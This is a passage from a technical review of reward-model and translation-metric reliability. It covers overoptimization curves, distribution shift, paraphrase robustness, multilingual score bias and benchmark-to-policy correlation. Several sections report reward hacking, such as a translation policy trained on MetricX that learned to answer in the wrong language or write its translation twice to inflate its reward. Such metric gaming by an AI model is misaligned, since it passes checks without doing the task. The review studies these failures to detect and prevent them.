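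For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b ln d. With the same coefficients (a = 1, b = 0.1), this is 0.9 − 0.1 ln d, which reaches zero only at ln d = 9, or d ≈ 8,100. The divergence there is about 66 million, far beyond any plausible training run. So the two formulas can't share coefficients, and Gao and colleagues fitted them separately. If b is 0.4 instead, R peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, a divergence of 20.

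Optimizing against larger proxy models, or proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher true rewards. Adding a KL penalty during training did not raise the true reward at a given distance d, and its effect was much like stopping earlier. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for a similar gain, so d can't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

The curves don't capture the effect of rater mistakes, because the gold model's choices define what is good. When people supply the ratings, the proxies can inherit their mistakes. A policy may then learn to write answers that raters wrongly prefer, and a curve based on more ratings of the same kind would not show the damage. The gold model is also similar in design to the proxies, so it may miss some of the same flaws.

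### Reinforcement learning with a translation metric

Translation research from 2026 shifts the focus from when to stop optimizing, which the smooth curves emphasize, to which outputs the policy finds. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate, using MetricX as the reward. They had source texts but no reference translations, so MetricX scored the outputs without references, on a scale from −25 to 0.

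For each source text, the policy writes eight translations. Each receives an advantage,

A = (r − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

and training makes translations with a positive advantage more probable. Suppose seven correct translations have equal rewards and an eighth, in the wrong language, scores slightly higher. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38, however small the difference in reward. A tiny error in the metric can therefore have a large effect on training, and the next round is likely to contain more translations like the eighth.

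The policy trained from LLaMAX3-8B, an open multilingual model, learned to write in the wrong language in most cases. The table compares three rewards. The spBLEU and xCOMET figures are for translation out of the main test languages. xCOMET gives the minimum score to output in the wrong language. The references averaged 62 tokens.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
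| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX, language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check, word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

All these runs included a small KL penalty, which did not prevent the collapse in the second row. The language check gives a reward of −25 to any translation that a language identifier flags as being in the wrong language. This stopped the most obvious failure, and the policy's xCOMET score improved, but spBLEU was still below its starting value. Liu and colleagues attribute this to translations with added content, but the average length had fallen slightly, so length alone doesn't explain the low spBLEU.

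Adding a word-alignment term to the reward penalizes added and missing content. An embedding model matches words in the source with words in the translation, and the term is 20 times the F1 score of these matches. Unmatched words lower precision if they are in the translation and recall if they are in the source. With this term, both xCOMET and spBLEU ended above their starting values.

The policy's average score from Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in the reward, also rose from 57.3 to 67.0 out of 100, so the policy probably did improve. But the evaluation used the same language identifier as the reward, so it could miss cases where the policy had learned to fool the identifier.

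Some failures would have been hard to anticipate from ordinary translations. In an early experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to write its translation twice. MetricX can work with or without a reference, and it apparently treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. The small model did this in every case, while the 8-billion-parameter models never did. More ratings of normal translations would not have prevented this, because the flaw is in how MetricX processes its input.

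Tuning on a metric does not always end in collapse. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes translation models made from Gemma 3 using reinforcement learning. The 12-billion-parameter model's average MetricX error score fell from 4.86 to 3.60, and its COMET score, which was not a target of the reinforcement learning, rose from 81.6 to 83.5. This is some evidence of real improvement, but Pombal and colleagues' results show that COMET and MetricX can both be wrong about the same translations.

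Kanojia and colleagues found that MetricX overrated specialized open models such as TranslateGemma. TranslateGemma may still translate much better than Gemma 3, but a MetricX score can't show how much better, or whether TranslateGemma is a better choice than a model that wasn't tuned on MetricX.

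## How accurate reward models remain on unfamiliar prompts and responses

Training against a metric changes only the outputs it scores. A reward model in use also has to score responses to prompts that were not in its rating data, for users whose preferences may differ from its raters'. Each of these changes can lower its accuracy, and new data usually brings several at once.

### Translated and scrambled text

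To separate new prompts from new responses, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model trained on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries. They used machine translation to put the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time:

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
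|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The gap between two rewards implies a probability that the higher-scoring response is better. Calibration error is the average difference between that probability and how often the model actually chooses correctly. Translating the responses removed about 30% of the model's accuracy advantage over the 50% from guessing, and translating the prompts removed 9%.

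The small loss on translated prompts is not very reassuring, because the reward model made little use of the prompt in the first place. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. A model that can rank two summaries without a readable post must be relying mostly on the summaries, like the translation-only model in WMT's test.

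Reward models don't normally have to score text with random words in it. When each word had a 25% chance of being altered, one prompt contained the phrase "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". LeVine and colleagues say that these changes don't represent any real-world shift and that the original preference may no longer hold when many words are altered, but they wanted a change whose size they could control. Translation is more natural, and it affected the model about as much as a 15% chance of altering each word. But it may also have blurred the differences between the summaries, which would make the pairs harder for anyone to judge. Neither test shows what happens when a policy learns to write fluent answers that the reward model overrates.

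The scrambled text revealed a problem with using a reward model's confidence as a warning of poor accuracy. When responses were only slightly damaged, accuracy fell faster than confidence. Confidence fell as far as accuracy only once the text was close to nonsense. A developer who watched for low confidence would therefore notice gibberish but could miss a moderate change in the responses.

*Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models built on LLaMA on a wider range of changes in the data, 69 in all. The models performed well under very large changes but often failed on examples designed to expose a particular mistake, such as prompts offering the model $100 for a wrong answer. They typically gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, a shortcut that partly explains both results.

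### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Preference datasets differ in more natural ways than scrambled text does. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models on three of them. Arena contains people's votes between chatbots. HH-RLHF contains people's choices between answers from an assistant that was meant to be helpful and harmless. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's choices between answers from many models. These are the accuracies of standard reward models built on Gemma-2B:

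| Trained on | Tested on Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 74.1% | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4% | 70.4% | 63.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4% | 58.0% | 77.7% |

Each column uses the same test pairs and labels throughout, so neither label noise nor a narrow range of quality can explain the differences within it. On HH-RLHF, the models trained on other datasets were 12 to 16 points less accurate than the one trained on HH-RLHF. But the model trained on UltraFeedback did as well on Arena as the one trained on Arena. UltraFeedback has about 15 times as many pairs as Arena, so a large and varied dataset can apparently make up for coming from a different source.

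Some of the accuracy lost on HH-RLHF may come from differences in what raters prefer, which a more accurate encoder would not fix. If HH-RLHF's raters favored a cautious answer to a dangerous question, and Arena's voters would have favored a full one, a model trained on Arena can encode both answers accurately and still give the higher score to the one HH-RLHF labels as worse.

### Reward models hidden in a policy

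Lin and colleagues mainly wanted to compare two kinds of reward model. The standard kind, with a linear head, is also called a scalar reward model. The other kind comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss with the reward defined as

r(x, y) = β × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π₀ is again the policy before training and β is a constant. An answer thus has a high reward if training has made it more probable. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable has a reward of 0.23. Every policy trained this way can also rank answers, which makes it an implicit reward model.

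Across three base models and the three datasets, scalar and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training source, averaging 76.6% and 76.7%. On data from other sources, the averages fell to 66.3% and 63.5%. Lin and colleagues report that implicit models trailed scalar ones by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. The change of data reduced accuracy by more, an average of 10.3 points for scalar models and 13.2 for implicit ones.

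Implicit reward models again did worse than scalar ones in two better-controlled tests. One changed the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles but kept the same raters. The other kept the same prompts but used new responses written by Llama 3 models. The difference also affected training. A DPO policy that beat GPT-4 in 10.1% of comparisons improved to 13.9% after two further rounds of training with a scalar model labelling the new answers, but only to 11.1% with an implicit model labelling them.

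### Why implicit models depend on particular words

Implicit and explicit reward models can have the same data, loss and base model, yet they generalize differently. Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, so the difference can't be explained by its having to learn both. An implicit model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers rises by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7. A model that solves a problem once in a billion attempts could therefore rank solutions perfectly and still solve it only about three times in a billion.

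They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the scalar model, but it never generated a correct route.

Their own explanation is that implicit models depend more on the exact words of an answer. Suppose the base model's internal vectors stay fixed and only the last layer learns. After one training step on a pair with vectors h⁺ and h⁻, a scalar model's reward for some other answer with vector h changes by

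Δr = ηg × h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where η is the learning rate and g is positive, and larger when the model has the pair in the wrong order. Only the vectors matter. A new answer gains if its vector is more like that of the chosen answer, even if the two have no words in common.

The last layer of a language model has a separate list of weights for each token. Training an implicit model on one-token answers to prefer "Yes" to "No" changes only the lists for those two tokens. "Sure" and "Never" keep their original lists, so their rewards remain equal and the model can only guess between them. Razin and colleagues proved that accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% in this setting, however good the vectors are. By contrast, the scalar model gets a new pair right whenever the direction that best separates the training vectors also separates the new ones.

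With longer answers, training can do harm. The change in an implicit model's reward is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in a training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient,

ρ = [1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − p − p′ + s

Here p is the probability of the new answer's token in the training answer's context, p′ is the probability of the training answer's token in the new answer's context, and s measures how closely the model's predictions in the two contexts match. Suppose the model gives "agree" and "concur" a probability of 0.5 each in both contexts, which makes s 0.5. If both answers use "agree", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If one uses "agree" and the other "concur", ρ is −0.5. Raising the reward of "I agree" then lowers the reward of "I concur", because a higher probability for one word leaves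 less for the other.

Razin and colleagues produced this effect in a simple experiment. They trained models to prefer four handwritten statements of agreement to four of disagreement, then paraphrased all eight. Scalar models ranked the paraphrases perfectly. Implicit models, which had ranked the original wording perfectly, were right about the paraphrases only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models toward preferring the paraphrased statements of disagreement.

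They then trained both kinds on real preference data, using six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | other mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
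| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results are the best evidence for the explanation. Implicit and scalar models were both almost perfect on the training source, but the implicit models fell nearly to chance on other mathematics problems. The UltraFeedback results support the explanation less clearly. Implicit models were worse than scalar models on reworded responses, but they were already worse on the original ones, and rewording reduced their accuracy by fewer points. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary held-out answers are also a kind of rewording.

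Implicit models also did better than scalar models when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. The theory does not explain this result, which conflicts with any general rule that implicit models generalize worse. Changing only the wording or language of the responses lowered scalar models' accuracy by almost 9 points, and those trained on mathematics did no better than guessing on chat and code.

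### Rewording that should change nothing

Wording also affects leading reward models that other teams trained. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 types of change to RewardBench, a widely used set of English preference pairs. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others were meant to mislead, such as adding the comment "# bad" after each line of the correct program. None of the changes should affect which response is better.

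All ten models tested became less accurate when the original pairs were changed, sometimes falling below chance. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so the benchmark did not reliably show which model was best.

One of the changes exposed a flaw in RewardBench. In its mathematics problems, the final answer always appears in a LaTeX box in the correct solution and under the heading "# Answer" in the incorrect one. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The mathematics tests by Razin and colleagues use some of the same problems, so format could have influenced their results, including the implicit models' surprising success.

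Wu and colleagues also trained a model to ignore wording. For a response y with a human score s and a paraphrase ỹ, they minimized

(r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

with α set to 10. The second term penalizes any difference in reward between the response and its paraphrase. The table gives accuracies before and after the changes, averaged over all the changes that apply:

| Type of prompt | Standard, before | Standard, after | With paraphrase term, before | With paraphrase term, after |
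|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points, so less natural changes account for much of the loss in the table. The extra term also improved accuracy under those changes, although training included only paraphrases. However, it lowered accuracy on the original pairs, and on safety prompts it made the model less accurate than the standard one even on the changed pairs.

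When the two models each chose the best of 64 answers, or chose answers for further training, an LLM judge preferred the more robust model's results in up to 59% of cases. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the training paraphrases, so the robust model may have learned some of the judge's preferences. Human ratings would show whether people also prefer its results.

### The same answers in other languages

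Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, translated RewardBench into 23 languages by machine and had people remove badly translated items. Besides scalar and implicit models, they tested generative reward models, which are LLM judges that write a verdict on the responses. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for generative models and by more than 8% for the other two kinds. Some of the models tested:

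| Model | Kind | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | generative | 83.5% | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| Gemma 2 9B | generative | 76.6% | 74.3% (Korean) | 77.8% (Dutch) |
| URM-Llama-3.1 8B | scalar | 76.2% | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| BTRM-Qwen-2 7B | scalar | 70.5% | 60.5% (Greek) | 75.5% (Portuguese) |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | implicit | 68.1% | 57.5% (Persian) | 73.6% (German) |

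Many of the generative models were much larger than the others, which could explain their smaller losses. Gemma 2 9B and URM-Llama-3.1 8B are a fairer comparison because they are similar in size and have almost the same average accuracy. Gemma's accuracy varied by 3.5 points between languages and URM's by 15.8. On ordinary chat, switching from English to other languages lowered Gemma's accuracy by less than a point and URM's by 21 points. Part of the loss comes from the test's translations, since accuracy was higher when they were better.

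Generative reward models can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs if their training data is narrow. *mR3* (2025) reports that the R3 reward models, which reason before giving a verdict and were trained only on English, led on the English RewardBench but lagged on multilingual tests. The 14-billion-parameter multilingual version averaged 85.0% on pairwise tests, slightly above its 120-billion-parameter teacher model. Scalar models have improved too. In *CroCo* (2026), Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beat all the original results on M-RewardBench.

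A reward model can have good pairwise accuracy and still score the same content differently depending on its language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four scalar models and four LLM judges the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic generally received the highest scores, and English, French and Italian received some of the lowest. For the scalar models, languages with a smaller share of web text tended to have higher average scores (a correlation of −0.81).

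On safety prompts, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. But a single score threshold for all languages accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One bad answer about free speech scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. The model still ranked it below the good answer in both languages, so the difference in scores did not affect pairwise accuracy.

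COMET's language bias came at least partly from its training ratings, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that scores tend to be higher when the base model assigns the text lower probability, though this doesn't explain all of the language effect.

They suggest that a policy could learn to raise its reward by switching languages. Their main experiment doesn't test this, because it translates the prompt along with the response. A policy would have to answer an English prompt in Hindi, and the reward model might penalize that heavily.

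### When the prompt determines which answer is best

In most benchmarks, each prompt has one better answer that nearly everyone would choose. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead tests cases where the best answer depends on what the user asks for. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 tasks, and the answers differed in features such as formality, length and technicality. For each answer, a language model then wrote a prompt that only that answer should suit. A request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for the short, formal answer, while a request for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop calls for the long, casual one.

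The best of 24 reward model configurations picked the right answer out of four 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Each answer is right for exactly one of the four prompts, so a model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the answers the same way would also score exactly 25%. If a model either followed the prompt perfectly or ignored it, a score of 49% would mean that it followed the prompt about a third of the time. This fits LeVine and colleagues' finding that a reward model could rank summaries without a readable prompt.

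In what Zhou and Li describe as a test of generalization across preferences, each preference is written into the prompt, so one reward function could in principle get every item right. The test therefore doesn't measure disagreement between people. If two users send the same prompt and want different answers, no function of the prompt and answer can satisfy both. Suppose 60% of the raters prefer short answers but only 40% of the eventual users do. Because of this difference alone, a reward model that always scores the short answer higher is right 60% of the time in testing and 40% in use.

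It is unclear whether RMGAP involves a shift in the data, since its answers are ordinary text from language models. It differs from the usual training pairs in that all four answers are competent and only the prompt determines which is best. RMGAP therefore mainly tests whether a reward model uses the prompt. The score is also hard to judge without human results. Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the items by hand but did not report how often people choose the intended answer, and two answers may suit some of the requests about equally well.

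### Scalar and generative models on new tasks

RMGAP also tested whether a model ranked the four answers identically when the prompt was reworded. "Consistency" below is the share of cases in which three wordings of a prompt gave the same ranking:

| Model | Kind | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
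| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | generative | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as a verifier | generative | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each | generative | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

A generative model with 235 billion parameters scored highest, but a scalar model with 8 billion scored almost as high and was far more consistent. Consistency is only useful with accuracy, since a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

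Qwen2.5-7B had a pairwise accuracy of 43.8% on RMGAP when it scored each answer separately, which is below chance, but 66.8% as a verifier. Ties may explain why separate scoring worked so poorly, because RMGAP counts a tie as a failure. They probably also explain why it worked poorly for the LLM judges in WMT's 2025 test.

Generative models have a clearer advantage on tasks that require reasoning. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, concludes that generative models usually beat scalar models built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, especially at selecting one of several answers. Scalar models had particular trouble when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changed. A generative model can work through a problem before judging a solution, and it tends to judge more accurately when it is better at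 solving such problems itself. So it should cope with a subject that is new to its reward training if the base model knows that subject well, but there is less reason to trust it on problems that the base model can't solve.

Generative reward models, which write out their verdicts, are still vulnerable to superficial changes in their input. In reWordBench, the three generative models lost about as much accuracy as the scalar ones.

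### Accuracy on a policy that keeps changing

All these tests use fixed responses, but reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why collecting more of the original data may not help. A reward model can seldom represent human judgment exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the training data. Once the policy produces different responses, another approximation would be better.

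Suppose answers improve with each example they include, up to four, and get worse after that. If a reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per example and is trained on answers with up to four, it will learn that more examples are better. When the policy starts producing answers with six to eight examples, the model will rank them in reverse order. Training on a million more answers with up to four examples would not correct this, because more examples do improve those answers.

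Ackermann and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old pairs from time to time, counting each pair more heavily if the current policy would be likely to write it. With π₀ as the policy that wrote the pairs, the weight is

w = [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] × [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

Weighting the pairs this way requires no new ratings, and on summarization and chatbot tasks it led to better policies than standard training. But the weights can become extreme. If both answers in a pair are 200 tokens long and the new policy makes every token 2% more probable, the pair's weight is about 2,750. A few pairs can then dominate the training. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes them less extreme but leaves some of the original error. And if none of the old answers had more than four examples, no weighting can teach the model that six are too many.

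*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) continually adapts the reward model to the policy's latest responses. On a task where the policy had to learn when to refuse a request, it trained faster and did better on new prompts than it did with a fixed reward model.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* provides direct evidence that a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers matters more than its accuracy on other models' answers. In its experiments, training against reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but not on the policy's own tended to raise the reward without raising true quality. Accuracy alone did not predict how much a policy would improve. Accuracy combined with the variance of the rewards was a better predictor, because a policy learns slowly when all its answers receive nearly the same reward.

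Accuracy does not always decline during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model using an LLM judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct as the reward, and compared these estimates with an answer key that the judge did not have. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, so the policy evidently did not learn to inflate its reward.

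That is a favorable case, because the run was short, the policy was small and the questions had definite answers. An average can also hide errors in both directions. Even so, a fixed benchmark can't provide this kind of measurement. The run also showed a limit on what an accurate reward can do. In 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, the answers were all right or all wrong, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from those groups.

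## Which metric failures predict reward model failures

Researchers have studied metrics for longer than reward models, and with more human ratings. A developer who can't test a reward model in every way might therefore use known metric failures to decide what to test first. That makes sense only if the metrics failed for reasons that also apply to reward models.

### From metrics to reward models

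Developers build both learned metrics and reward models by fitting a pre-trained model to a limited set of human judgments. How well either one scores text unlike the text people judged depends on what the pre-trained model represents and what it happened to learn from those judgments.

The next step in the argument is that metrics failed because of this fitting or because of optimization, not because of anything peculiar to translation. There is good evidence for this for some failures. A thousand in-domain ratings improved COMET on biomedical text with no change to its design, and faithfulness metrics learned to score copying in summaries, which involve no translation. But the step is false for other failures. A bad reference can't affect a reward model that uses no reference, and a narrow range of quality lowers agreement for any scorer, fitted or not.

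Finally, reward models are used on a wider range of inputs than quality metrics and are optimized against more strongly. Most users of COMET only use it to compare translation systems. A reward model may have to score an answer to any request, and thousands of reinforcement learning updates can push the policy toward answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Broader training data partly makes up for this. For example, the model trained on UltraFeedback did as well on Arena's votes as the model trained on those votes.

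If these steps hold for a given failure, reward models should show it too, though we can't estimate the size of the failure from this argument. Few researchers have tested the connection directly. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* found that fewer than 10% of the citations in either field are to work in the other.

### Objections

A source text largely fixes what a translation must convey, while an open request has many good answers. Metrics would be a poor guide to reward models if they succeeded by checking the source, but often they didn't. In WMT's 2025 test, COMETKiwi had access to the source and still ranked systems less accurately than a model given only the translations. The difference between the tasks does affect the size of the failures, because rated answers to open requests cover less of what a policy might write. Reward models could well do worse than metrics did.

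Reward models also learn from pairs, which prevents one of COMET's failures. COMET gives Gujarati translations lower scores partly because the ones it was trained on were poor. A reward model can't learn a usual score for a language from the Bradley–Terry loss, because the loss doesn't depend on any part of the score that is determined by the prompt alone. But this also means that the level of the scores can drift between languages. Reward models can still learn shortcuts from pairs, since the two answers can differ in length or formatting.

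Today's reward models are built on larger pre-trained models, which should help most where the pre-trained model is the weak point. LLM judges, for example, ranked new translation systems far better than COMETKiwi did. Size helps less where the ratings are the problem. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* tested how well models judge whether an article supports a summary, using 7,793 summaries in several languages. A fine-tuned metric had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for general language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The metric was trained on ratings from the same collection, so the result mainly shows how much in-domain ratings help.

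The last objection is that people disagree more about open answers, so rater disagreement may explain the low accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) compared reward models with 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers. The best reward model matched 67% of the votes, and the best LLM judges, as an ensemble, matched 69%.

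Disagreement between voters can hide a reward model's failures as well as look like them. Suppose 30% of votes go to the worse answer. A reward model that is right 90% of the time then matches 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of votes. One that is right 80% of the time makes twice as many mistakes but still matches 62%.

### The failures one by one

None of these objections defeats the whole argument, but each affects some failures more than others, so the table treats the failures separately.

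| Pattern | Seen in metrics | Prediction for a reward model | Borne out? | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of similar quality | Every metric agreed less with people on translations without major errors | Worse choices as the policy improves, even if errors stay the same size | Yes, by arithmetic; few direct measurements | Get two independent ratings for a few hundred current answers and estimate the error variance |
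| Unfamiliar subject | Fine-tuned metrics lost their lead over BERTScore on biomedical text | Lower accuracy on prompts unlike the rated ones | Partly; large, varied training data can prevent it | Compare with a simple baseline on a few hundred pairs from the new field |
| Unfamiliar language | COMET trailed chrF++ in eight of ten African languages | Worse rankings, and scores that aren't comparable between languages | Yes, both | Translate pairs with known winners; check accuracy and average score |
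| Failures absent from the ratings | COMET scored Russian almost as highly as the Ukrainian it should have been | High rewards for some useless answers | Yes for a translation metric used as a reward; little tested elsewhere | Score empty, repetitive, off-topic and wrong-language answers |
| New kinds of system | COMETKiwi could hardly rank the newest translation systems | Lower accuracy on a newer policy's answers | Mostly, though accuracy held up in one short training run | Rate pairs that the current policy wrote |
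| Shortcuts | Faithfulness metrics followed copying | Extra reward for length, formatting or agreement | Yes for formatting and wording | Add or remove the feature while keeping the content |
| Optimization | People found translations selected with one metric no better than ordinary ones | Reward keeps rising after quality has peaked | Yes, with human ratings and with gold reward models | Have people compare optimized and ordinary answers without knowing which is which |

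The prediction about optimization has the best support, because researchers have seen human preference fall while a reward model's score rose. The evidence on languages and formatting is also good, since those tests kept the content of the answers roughly fixed. The prediction about useless answers depends most on the analogy between metrics and reward models, but it is also the easiest to test, because empty answers don't need human ratings.

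### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Most developers instead look up a reward model's accuracy on a public benchmark. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that this accuracy may not match performance in best-of-n selection, search or reinforcement learning. Part of the mismatch arises because a reward model has to get three comparisons right to pick the best of four answers. If it gets each one right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, it picks the best answer only 34% of the time. The best scalar model in Zhou and Li's test had the same pairwise accuracy but picked the best answer 49% of the time, so its errors were evidently concentrated in some of the items.

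Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link between accuracy and results in a controlled setting. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B and flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold model, standing in for human judgment, with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 combinations, they optimized a policy against the proxy and calculated

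share of possible gain = [J(proxy policy) − J(start)] / [J(gold policy) − J(start)]

Here J is a policy's average gold reward, and the gold policy is the one optimized directly against the gold model. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. But proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different results.

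That shouldn't happen if errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality. The earlier formulas for accuracy and selection then combine into

real share of a gain in score = sin²[π × (accuracy − 1/2)]

At 75% accuracy, half of any gain is real, and at 85%, 79% of the gain is real. Wen and colleagues derived the same relationship in a different form and found outliers. As best-of-n selection became stronger, the true reward hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another. Rare but large errors could explain this, because they barely affect accuracy.

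Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, which is within the noise. The quality of the responses being compared mattered more. Pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted best-of-n results, while pairs of an excellent and a middling response best predicted PPO results. This fits with PPO optimizing more strongly, so the reward model has to score better responses.

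Testing on the policy's own responses did not reliably help, possibly because Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in random label noise. Such noise probably reduces accuracy about equally on all responses. Reward models from different developers have more specific weaknesses, so the choice of test responses may matter more for them.

Frick and colleagues used nine such models to build training data for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer a reward model ranked highest became the chosen answer, and one drawn at random from its ranking became the rejected answer. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where users judged them in 12,190 votes.

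A reward model's accuracy on earlier Arena votes had a correlation of 0.77 with the rating of the policy trained with it. Accuracy in the reward model's weakest categories had a slightly higher correlation, 0.80. How closely its ranking of 20 language models matched people's ranking had almost no correlation with the policy's rating. Metrics show the same gap between system-level and segment-level agreement.

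These numbers are rough. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and 0.77 was the best result among many measures. Most of the training prompts also came from the same pool as the votes, so the test used familiar data. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, but Frick and colleagues had chosen popular models with high RewardBench scores, which narrowed the range of scores. Even so, four of the nine trained policies rated slightly below the original Llama, and RewardBench would not have identified them.

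Human votes are limited too, because both they and the training data rely on human approval, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. If people like a confident mistake, the reward model learns to reward it, and the voters then approve of the policy that makes it.

### Good at selecting, poor at training

The sharpest contrast between best-of-n and reinforcement learning comes from *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven sets of tasks such as mathematics and coding. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tasks. The team had also tried generating the answers with stronger models,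 but too many of their answers were correct for the choice to matter, which is another effect of a narrow range of quality.

Malik and colleagues then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training:

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
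| The same, deliberately trained badly | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different base model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

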